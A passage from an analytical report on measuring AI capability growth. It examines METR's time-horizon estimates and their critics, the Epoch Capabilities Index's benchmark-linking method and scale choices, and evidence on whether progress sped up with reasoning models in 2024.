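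The relationship is stronger at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose at close to the expected rate elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

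This makes some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less impressive, because models crossed the easy part of the scale during that period. It can't explain the later growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320, because each doubling in that range was a substantial step.

Many of the human times are also estimates, and they are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. In the original suite, METR had no usable human attempt for 21 of the HCAST tasks. In the January version, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than before.

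Another problem is that METR takes its task times for HCAST and RE-Bench only from successful human attempts, which were 286 of 558. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the tasks are harder than their listed lengths suggest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

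The doubling time was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues had also expressed more confidence in the slope than in any one model's time horizon. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, whose short times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower, but lacked the data to test this.

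Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the human sample as very small and biased towards METR's peers. METR's description of the sample partly supports this criticism, since most of the contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR is more concerned that the contractors didn't know the projects they were working on. On a few of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success matched the contractors' times much better than it matched the maintainers' times. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

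### Clean tasks and real work

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to save a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. Maintainers rejected many SWE-bench repairs that had passed the tests, which suggests that automatic scoring alone makes a considerable difference.

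METR agrees that real work is messier than its test tasks and has tried to measure the effect. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half. This is evidence against a plateau on messy work, though even the messiest task in the suite is scored automatically.

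The tasks also cover only software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and expects time horizons across all economically useful work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Growth rates can differ even within software. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suspect that the time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench tasks are too short, which would make early models look weaker and growth look faster.

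In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures from AI companies to calculate that, in actual work, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. He argues that estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI, and that the gap is growing.

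OpenAI's estimates may refer to its own researchers, who know the code. If so, a task that takes them 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors between 80 minutes and five hours. Naam's figure of 33 times implies an expected time horizon of about nine hours, so the difference in familiarity could explain much of the gap but probably not all of it.

The growth rate depends on which success level one uses. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates for two lengths of task. Applying METR's formula to them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, produces rough time horizons:

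| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% time horizon doubled in about five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents had become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% values lie far below the task lengths in the data, although the October value agrees with Naam's. If the pattern is real, both sides are partly right, because growth on OpenAI's research tasks was close to METR's pace at 50% success but far slower at the reliability level Naam considers.

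### METR's measurements after May 2026

METR has since tried other ways of measuring agents on long tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% increase in speed. Six models had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the training speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The measure has no pass mark, so it can't saturate in the same way, but the estimate of human cost is very uncertain and comes from a single contest.

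In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The five tasks included a low-budget version of the speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments to judge. Anthropic gave METR access for ten working days and could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

The largest update came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a new version of the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's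 staff considered useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

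## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the search for one scale

Each test discussed so far was useful for only part of the period. GLUE became too easy for the best models in 2019 and MMLU in 2023, and by 2026 METR had few tasks left that the newest agents failed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by linking dozens of benchmarks, which lets people compare models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark.

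### Linking tests through shared models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Three of the five researchers worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study and makes some of the models in it. They published their code. Their formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

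where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The formula is the same S-curve as for exam scores, with a guessing floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. It comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing, but that theory works with right and wrong answers to single questions. Ho and colleagues use only a benchmark's average, so nearly 16,000 MMLU questions count as one result.

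A small example shows how the linking works. Solving the formula for ability gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the score. Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Three models have these scores:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 |

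Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 0. Model B scores 88%, which puts it at 2. B scores only 27% on the hard benchmark, which means its ability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Model C's ability is one unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty, at 4. A and C have no test in common, but B took both, so A and C can be placed on the same scale, four units apart. The formula also predicts that C would score about 98% on the easy benchmark and A about 5% on the hard one.

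The answer depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and C's ability only 3. B's results fit both possibilities, because one shared model can place a benchmark on the scale but can't determine its slope. Testing A on the hard benchmark would hardly help, because A should score 4.7% if the slope is 1 and 0.7% if it is 2, a difference of four questions in a hundred. A benchmark's slope therefore has to be estimated from models whose scores on it are not close to 0% or 100%.

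Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the tests. They then estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The formula includes neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't force newer or larger models to score higher.

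Epoch AI ran five of the index's benchmarks itself with consistent settings, but the other results came from outside testers, who often used different harnesses for different models. When a model had several results on one benchmark, the researchers used the highest, which somewhat favors frequently tested models.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

Benchmark scores determine the relative sizes of the gaps between models, but not the scale's zero or unit. In the example, someone could multiply every ability and difficulty by ten, add 100 to each, and divide the slopes by ten. The three models would then have abilities of 100, 120 and 140, and every predicted score would stay the same.

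Two choices settle the matter. In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead fixes the two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The Celsius scale originally worked the same way, with fixed values for the freezing and boiling points of water. GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C.

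With the paper's estimates, a gap of 20 ECI points equals 0.84 of the original units. On a test with WinoGrande's slope, that gap multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.3 (e^0.84). On a test five times as steep, it multiplies them by about 67 (e^4.2). An ECI point therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor on any one benchmark, but the factor varies with the benchmark's slope.

### How well one number predicts the scores

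The fitted curves account for 86% of the variation in the scores, and the typical error is about ten percentage points. The predictions are better for benchmarks with more data, with an average R² of 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

Difficulty estimates are less reliable for the newest and hardest tests. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates their difficulty. The method also fixes the maximum score at 100%, which models may be unable to reach if a benchmark has faulty answers. If flawed tasks keep every model below about 84% on SWE-bench Verified, for example, the index underrates the models at the top of that benchmark. The other benchmarks in the index reduce this effect.

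As an outside check, the team compared abilities with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. By this formula, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in ability, or about 4.5 ECI points. The combined score predicted performance on agent tasks better than most single benchmarks did. FrontierMath had a higher R² of 0.97, but on only about ten models.

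Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with a known answer. They simulated models whose abilities rose steadily and then faster, gave each one a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks, and discarded scores near 0% or 100% before running the analysis. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection about four times slower. When the data contained no change of pace, the method still reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. The team recommends treating a detected change as a reason to investigate further. The test was also easy in one important way, because each simulated model had exactly one ability, which may not be true of real models.

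### Uncertainty and the missing early years

To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI refits the index to 500 random resamples of its data. These are some of the 90% intervals, in the data of September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6–71.8 | 39.2 |
| PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 114.7 | 106.0–127.1 | 21.1 |
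| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

The top of GPT-4's interval reaches the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 15 months later. Early models have wide intervals partly because they have results on fewer tests, and weak ones like StableLM score near the floor on most of those.

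The anchoring also affects the widths of the intervals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their scores, so uncertainty about the gap between them widens the other models' intervals instead. Suppose a new fit makes the raw gap between the two anchors 10% smaller and leaves Claude Fable 5's raw distance from GPT-5 unchanged. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 would then rise from 12.5 points to 13.9. The effect grows with distance from the anchors, so future models will have wider intervals unless Epoch AI moves an anchor closer to them.

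There is very little data to fit for the years before 2023. Ho and colleagues left 2019 to 2022 out of their main analysis because they had only a handful of models from those years and about 100 scores for them. Epoch AI's September 2026 trend likewise starts with GPT-4, which Epoch considers the first real frontier model in its standard data.

Extending the index back to 2018 would be even harder. Only three of the 38 benchmarks existed when OpenAI released GPT-1, and a model needs four results for inclusion. GPT-1's published scores also come from copies fine-tuned for each task, and GLUE, the main benchmark of that year, is not among the 38. Researchers could run GPT-1 on newer tests, but on most of them it would score near zero or no better than guessing, the same problem model A had in the example. Intermediate models could in principle connect GPT-1 to GPT-5, but each comparison would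 add error.

When Ho and colleagues did include the sparse early data, a version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users were less impressed. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable. They also warn that the estimate for GPT-3 is especially unreliable.

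### How scores move when the index is re-estimated

A model's ECI can change after its release, even though the model stays the same, because new benchmarks and new results on old models alter the fit. Adding the early data changed GPT-4's ability from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5's from 2.65 to 2.61, which reduced the gap between them by about 6%.

Larger shifts appear over a longer period. Converting the paper's 2025 estimates with the anchor formula allows a comparison with Epoch AI's figures of September 2026:

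| Model | 2025 estimate, converted to ECI | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

Most scores moved by one or two points, and rounding in the published abilities accounts for a few tenths of that. These changes are small compared with the 27 points between Claude 2 and o3, but large enough to reverse close rankings. In 2025 o1-mini was ahead of GPT-4.5 and o1 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4, but by September 2026 both orders had switched. The earlier scores for o1-mini and Claude Opus 4 are at the edge of their 2026 intervals, so the intervals don't seem to cover every source of change between editions. As with METR's revisions, growth rates should be calculated from scores in a single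 edition.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nothing justifies treating a rise from 130 to 140 points on the ECI as the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. A degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has an equivalent unit for ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

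Lewis's criticism of the index centres on the S-curve, because its shape determines how far apart the models are. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41 units of ability and going from 85% to 95% as 1.21. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the two gains would count equally. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the data as well as the S-curve did, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. Two scales can therefore fit the same scores equally well but differ on which improvement was larger.

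The choice of curve changes the fine detail more than the overall picture. Lewis acknowledges this and finds that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but much weaker evidence about the speed of progress, because almost any evenly spread set of scores would correlate highly with rank.

The disagreement is easiest to see between the ECI and the time horizon, and it comes mostly from their different scales. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes after METR's March correction, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 719. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the ECI, the same update is worth 5 points, from 150 to 155, which is less than the gap of about 7 points between o1-preview and its successor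 o1. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, an increase in the time horizon from 293 to 719 minutes corresponds to about 6 ECI points, so the two measures are largely consistent. The time horizon chart curves steeply upwards because it uses minutes, while the ECI chart is nearly straight because it uses something close to the logarithm of minutes.

Lewis doubts that minutes are the more natural unit. The time people need seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady gain in an agent's ability would show up as exponential growth in the time horizon. But one could also argue that employers pay for time, so minutes matter more than any hidden ability. Which unit is better depends on what the reader wants to know.

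A stricter version of the method would require all benchmarks to have the same slope, so that each additional point of ability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every benchmark. Researchers would have to discard most existing benchmarks, and Lewis notes that the resulting scale would still measure only how well models answer benchmark questions.

According to Lewis, Epoch AI's explanation of the index treats the ECI as linear in capability, but accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to it. Ho and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they say that the meaning of a score of 3 is unclear and suggest comparing differences in score with the gap between two familiar models. By that method, o1-mini was about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. This makes the numbers easier to picture, but doesn't show which tasks a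 model two jumps beyond GPT-5 could do.

The objection succeeds against claims about how much more capable AI became in a given year. It barely weakens the claim that one model is generally stronger than another, or that the index itself rose faster in one period than in an earlier one. The scores alone aren't enough to determine whether ability also rose faster.

### Uneven skills and the choice of benchmarks

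A single number works well only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Mostly they are, but Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham, who analysed much the same data and found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

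Because the index has only one dimension, a model's score also depends on the mix of tests. Splitting a coding benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of coding in the index and raise the scores of models that are good at it, without adding any new questions. The 38 benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A different but equally defensible selection would move specialised models up or down, even if every test result stayed the same.

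The selection of benchmarks also depends on the models. Designers build benchmarks that current models fail but that the next ones might pass, and testers stop using those that no longer distinguish the leading models. As developers concentrated on reasoning and code, many new benchmarks covered those skills. Lewis compares this to tilting the measuring axis towards the direction in which models are moving. He found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values.

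The fitted slopes should correct for differences in steepness, since a ten-point gain reflects a smaller increase in ability on a steeper benchmark. But the correction assumes that every benchmark follows an S-curve, and that these curves differ only in position and steepness. If some have long flat stretches or sudden jumps, an apparent change in the models may be a property of the tests.

Ho and colleagues tested one form of this problem by comparing benchmarks that major developers report in their announcements with benchmarks that they don't, using only tests from 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, slightly less than the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the result is not statistically significant. Selective reporting or training for particular tests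 is therefore unlikely to account for much of the trend. The comparison doesn't address Lewis's broader concern, because the unreported benchmarks may have shifted towards reasoning as well.

Dropping benchmarks at random is similarly reassuring. In 100 such trials, the yearly growth of the best models had a median of 0.54 units and a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64, close to the main estimate of 0.55. So no small group of benchmarks drives the result, but every trial draws on the same collection and shares its bias.

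### An audit of the forecasting evidence

The ECI depends on having results for different models on several of the same tests. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined how often the wider public record contains such overlaps. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones from training compute and agent performance, but concluded that the data could not support such forecasts. The audit covers 62 systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

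Only seven of the 62 models have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates exist for all 35 models with openly published parameters but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. Time horizons exist for 26 of the closed models and none of the open ones. A line fitted to those seven would be weak evidence about the rest, because developers decide what to disclose and the missing data are far from random.

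Changing tests creates another break. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original and January 2026 task sets. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so the revision stretched the scale as well as shifting it. For six models with scores on both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, gains on the two tests were almost the same size on the log-odds scale (a slope of 0.98), but in percentage points, differences were 1.31 times as large on the new test. Lewis's objection applies here too, since the conclusion depends on the chosen unit.

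With so few shared models, Costa's comparisons could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions. Testers could solve this by running a fixed panel of older models, spread across the range of ability, on each new benchmark, which would cost little compared with training a model.

Costa also warns that the evidence comes from few sources, since METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. That share exaggerates the problem, because it counts two results for each of the 26 models with a METR measurement, one at 50% success and one at 80%, and because Costa chose the systems for a study of compute and capability. A sample built around benchmark scores would look very different, as the 1,324 results in Ho and colleagues' data show. The audit is also a preprint by a single researcher. Its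 finding about the seven models is more robust because it requires only a count, and it explains why so few studies can relate agent performance to the resources behind it.

### Five models on four measures

If a single ability underlies the different indicators, they should at least rank models in roughly the same order. Five models from April to June 2025 provide a small test. The context windows and 80% lengths are from Epoch AI, and the ECI scores are from its September 2026 edition. The time horizons are rounded values from METR's original version and are available for three of the five models.

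| Model | Context window | 80% length (tokens) | ECI (90% interval) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10M | 464 | 130.5 (125.8–132.0) | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 2,434 | 137.5 (134.7–139.0) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200K | 2,530 | 143.0 (140.9–144.5) | about 80 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 1M | 876,930 | 145.8 (144.1–147.6) | about 40 minutes |
| o3 | 200K | 125,941 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | about 90 minutes |

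Ranking the five models by context window almost reverses their ranking by ECI. In seven of the eight pairs with different windows, the model with the larger window has the lower ECI. Llama 4 Scout has the longest window and the lowest ECI, about equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from ten months earlier. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, and both windows and ability grew over the whole period since 2018. But among models released around the same time, a long window was a design decision that did not indicate general ability.

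The 80% length agrees with the ECI much better. The two measures order nine of the ten pairs of models the same way. The exception is o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ECI intervals overlap. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the story-comprehension test Fiction.liveBench contributes to both measures. The gaps between models also differ greatly in size across the two measures. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 have nearly the same 80% length but are 5.5 ECI points apart. Reasoning probably explains much of this mismatch, since Claude Opus 4's 80% length rises to 10,562 tokens in the entry marked "8k".

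Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECI is nearly three points above that of Claude Opus 4 and its 80% length is hundreds of times greater, but its time horizon is only half as long. Converting the ECI scores with Ho and colleagues' formula gives expected time horizons of about 60 minutes for Claude Opus 4, 95 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 115 for o3. On METR's tasks, Claude's time horizon was somewhat longer than expected, and Gemini's was less than half the expected length.

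Measurement error may explain part of the gap, since METR's intervals are wide, but the gap's direction fits the pattern in the benchmark data. METR's tasks are mostly software work, where Claude models tend to exceed their predicted scores and Gemini models tend to fall short. The same pattern appeared later in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost identical ECI scores, 149.97 and 150, but in METR's January 2026 version the time horizon of Opus 4.5 is about one and a half times as long as GPT-5's. The index would not help a developer choose between those two for a coding agent, but testing them on the actual kind of work might show a useful difference.

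## Whether progress sped up in 2024

Steady progress makes a straight line on a chart of ECI scores, or of time horizons on a logarithmic axis, and a speed-up bends the line upward. A few noisy points can also look bent by chance. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for a real bend by fitting different curves to earlier results and checking which best predicted later ones. Three of its four measures showed a speed-up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The cause of the speed-up and how long it will last are less certain.

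### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI used these four series of results:

- The ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes the series back to March 2022.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, in the January 2026 version.
- A mathematics index, which combines competition problems with the much harder FrontierMath.
- An index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model writes a machine-learning program and scores according to how accurately the program classifies data. The model has five attempts and no outside tools.

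The mathematics index uses the same kind of S-curve and the same scale as the ECI, but it draws on results on individual questions instead of benchmark averages.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. Here y is the score, t is the time in years, and the other letters are numbers to estimate:

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | constant |
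| Reasoning split | two unconnected straight lines | one pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | one or two joined straight lines | constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | rises as a power of time |
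| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

For the time horizon, y is a logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time and an exponential curve means a doubling time that keeps shrinking. Only the reasoning split and the line with a bend can represent a slowdown, so the test could detect many forms of acceleration but was poorly suited to detecting a plateau.

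### Predicting six months ahead

A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, whether or not it is right, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. It then added the next result, fitted the curves again and made new predictions, until it ran out of data. The main measure of error was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff:

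RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )

where yᵢ is the actual score of model i, ŷᵢ is the predicted score and n is the number of models. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

The ECI scores of September 2026 can illustrate one step. Five models set records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and a straight line fitted to their scores rises by 2.3 points a year. It predicts 129.2 for o1-mini's release date and 129.8 for o1's. The actual scores were 136.6 and 142.7, so the root mean square error is about 10.5 points. Epoch AI's own line would have been steeper because its data included GPT-3.5, but still far too low for o1.

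Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a sudden jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. To test how stable the ranking of curves was, Epoch AI left out single results, or blocks of days in the daily series, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves met this threshold on each metric. The data therefore support a speed-up much better than they support any particular growth rate.

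The test makes the evidence for the reasoning split look stronger than it is. Epoch AI included that curve because it already knew that reasoning models had arrived, which a forecaster in 2023 would not have known. The predictions therefore test the slopes of the two lines but not the decision to draw two lines. The three metrics also cover many of the same models, and FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. However, the time horizon is based on quite different tasks, and a fault in the ECI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

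A straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools make it unlike the work developers have recently trained models to do. The series also includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and the first cutoff came after o1's release. The analysis could easily have missed a moderate change of pace, so WeirdML is weak evidence against a general speed-up.

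### Why the break came before o1

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI had looked for a single date on which the ECI's growth changed. It used 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates. For each date it fitted two straight lines that had to meet there, then kept the date with the smallest squared errors. It later fitted separate lines to reasoning and other models. The estimates differ in both timing and size:

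| Series | When the pace changed | Pace before, or without reasoning | Pace after, or with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, two joined lines | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
| ECI, separate lines | September 2024 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |
| METR's time horizon, original version | October 2024 | – | 40% faster |

The joined lines imply that growth sped up to about 1.9 times the old pace, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. They fit better than one straight line even after a penalty for the two extra parameters. In 2,000 random resamples of the records, they fit better about 90% of the time under one standard penalty and 80% under a stricter one.

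The date of the speed-up is less certain. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. Taken literally, this means the speed-up began before the release of the reasoning models that are supposed to have caused it.

A large part of the explanation is that the two lines have to meet. Reasoning models arrived with a jump, and joined lines cannot jump. They can only imitate one by starting the steep section early. The separate lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 show how early. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 points and the line for other models at 132.6. Their slopes, before rounding, were 14.2 and 6.4 points a year. Extended backwards, the lines meet

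(137.3 − 132.6) / (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

earlier, in February 2024. No reasoning model existed then, but that is where two joined lines with these slopes would have to bend.

A dating problem may also have moved the break earlier, since one misplaced point near the bend can affect a fit to only 17 records. In the data for the joined lines, Epoch AI lists one Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with 132.3 points. The September 2026 data list a May 2024 version with 127.2 points and a September 2024 version with 132.7. The earlier analysis therefore seems to have given the May release the score of a model that came out four months later.

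But some of the speed-up probably began before o1. In the September 2026 data, the best score for a non-reasoning model rose from 126.5 points with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later. This gain of 11 points in a year is much closer to the rate for reasoning models than to the 6 points of the fitted line. The fitted line is shallow because it starts with GPT-4, and the record rose by only 0.3 points over the following 11 months. Starting from Claude 3 Opus, at the end of that lull, makes growth look as fast as possible, but the gain still suggests that better ordinary training contributed to the faster pace of 2024.

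Progress in 2024 may have returned to an earlier speed after a slow year instead of reaching a new one. In the data behind the joined lines, the record rose by about 13 points a year between Google's GLaM model of December 2021 and GPT-4. The evidence is thin, because GLaM's 90% interval is 27 points wide and the index has few results from that period. Another reason for caution is that, in simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method reported a change of pace in 38% of cases where none existed.

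### A lasting change of pace

If reasoning models started a new and lasting trend, the faster growth should have continued into 2026. A line drawn through the scores of o1-mini and GPT-5 uses no results from after August 2025, so it can serve as a forecast. Its slope is 14.8 points a year. These are the values that different assumptions give for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra:

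| Basis of the estimate | ECI on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's score plus growth at 8.3 points a year, the pace before April 2024 | 158.9 |
| Line from o1-mini to GPT-5 | 165.9 |
| Epoch AI's line through 13 reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 165.3 (90% interval 162.0–170.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra's actual score | 167 |

Astra came within about a point of the forecast and eight points above the older pace. The faster growth had by then lasted two years, which is hard to explain as luck with a few models or as a single jump in 2024. (Astra's score comes from a slightly later edition of the index than the others, but a shift of one or two points would not change the comparison much.)

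The same scores don't clearly show whether progress sped up again in late 2025, because the result depends heavily on where the two years are split. Splitting them at GPT-5 gives 14.8 points a year before and 15.8 after. Splitting them two months later, at GPT-5 Pro, gives 12.8 and 18.4, because the record score barely rose in those two months.

### A temporary gain from reinforcement learning

Some people who accept that progress sped up expect it to slow again, because reinforcement learning began as a very small part of training. While spending on it is small, a company can increase that spending tenfold several times without much effect on its total budget. Once it makes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself.

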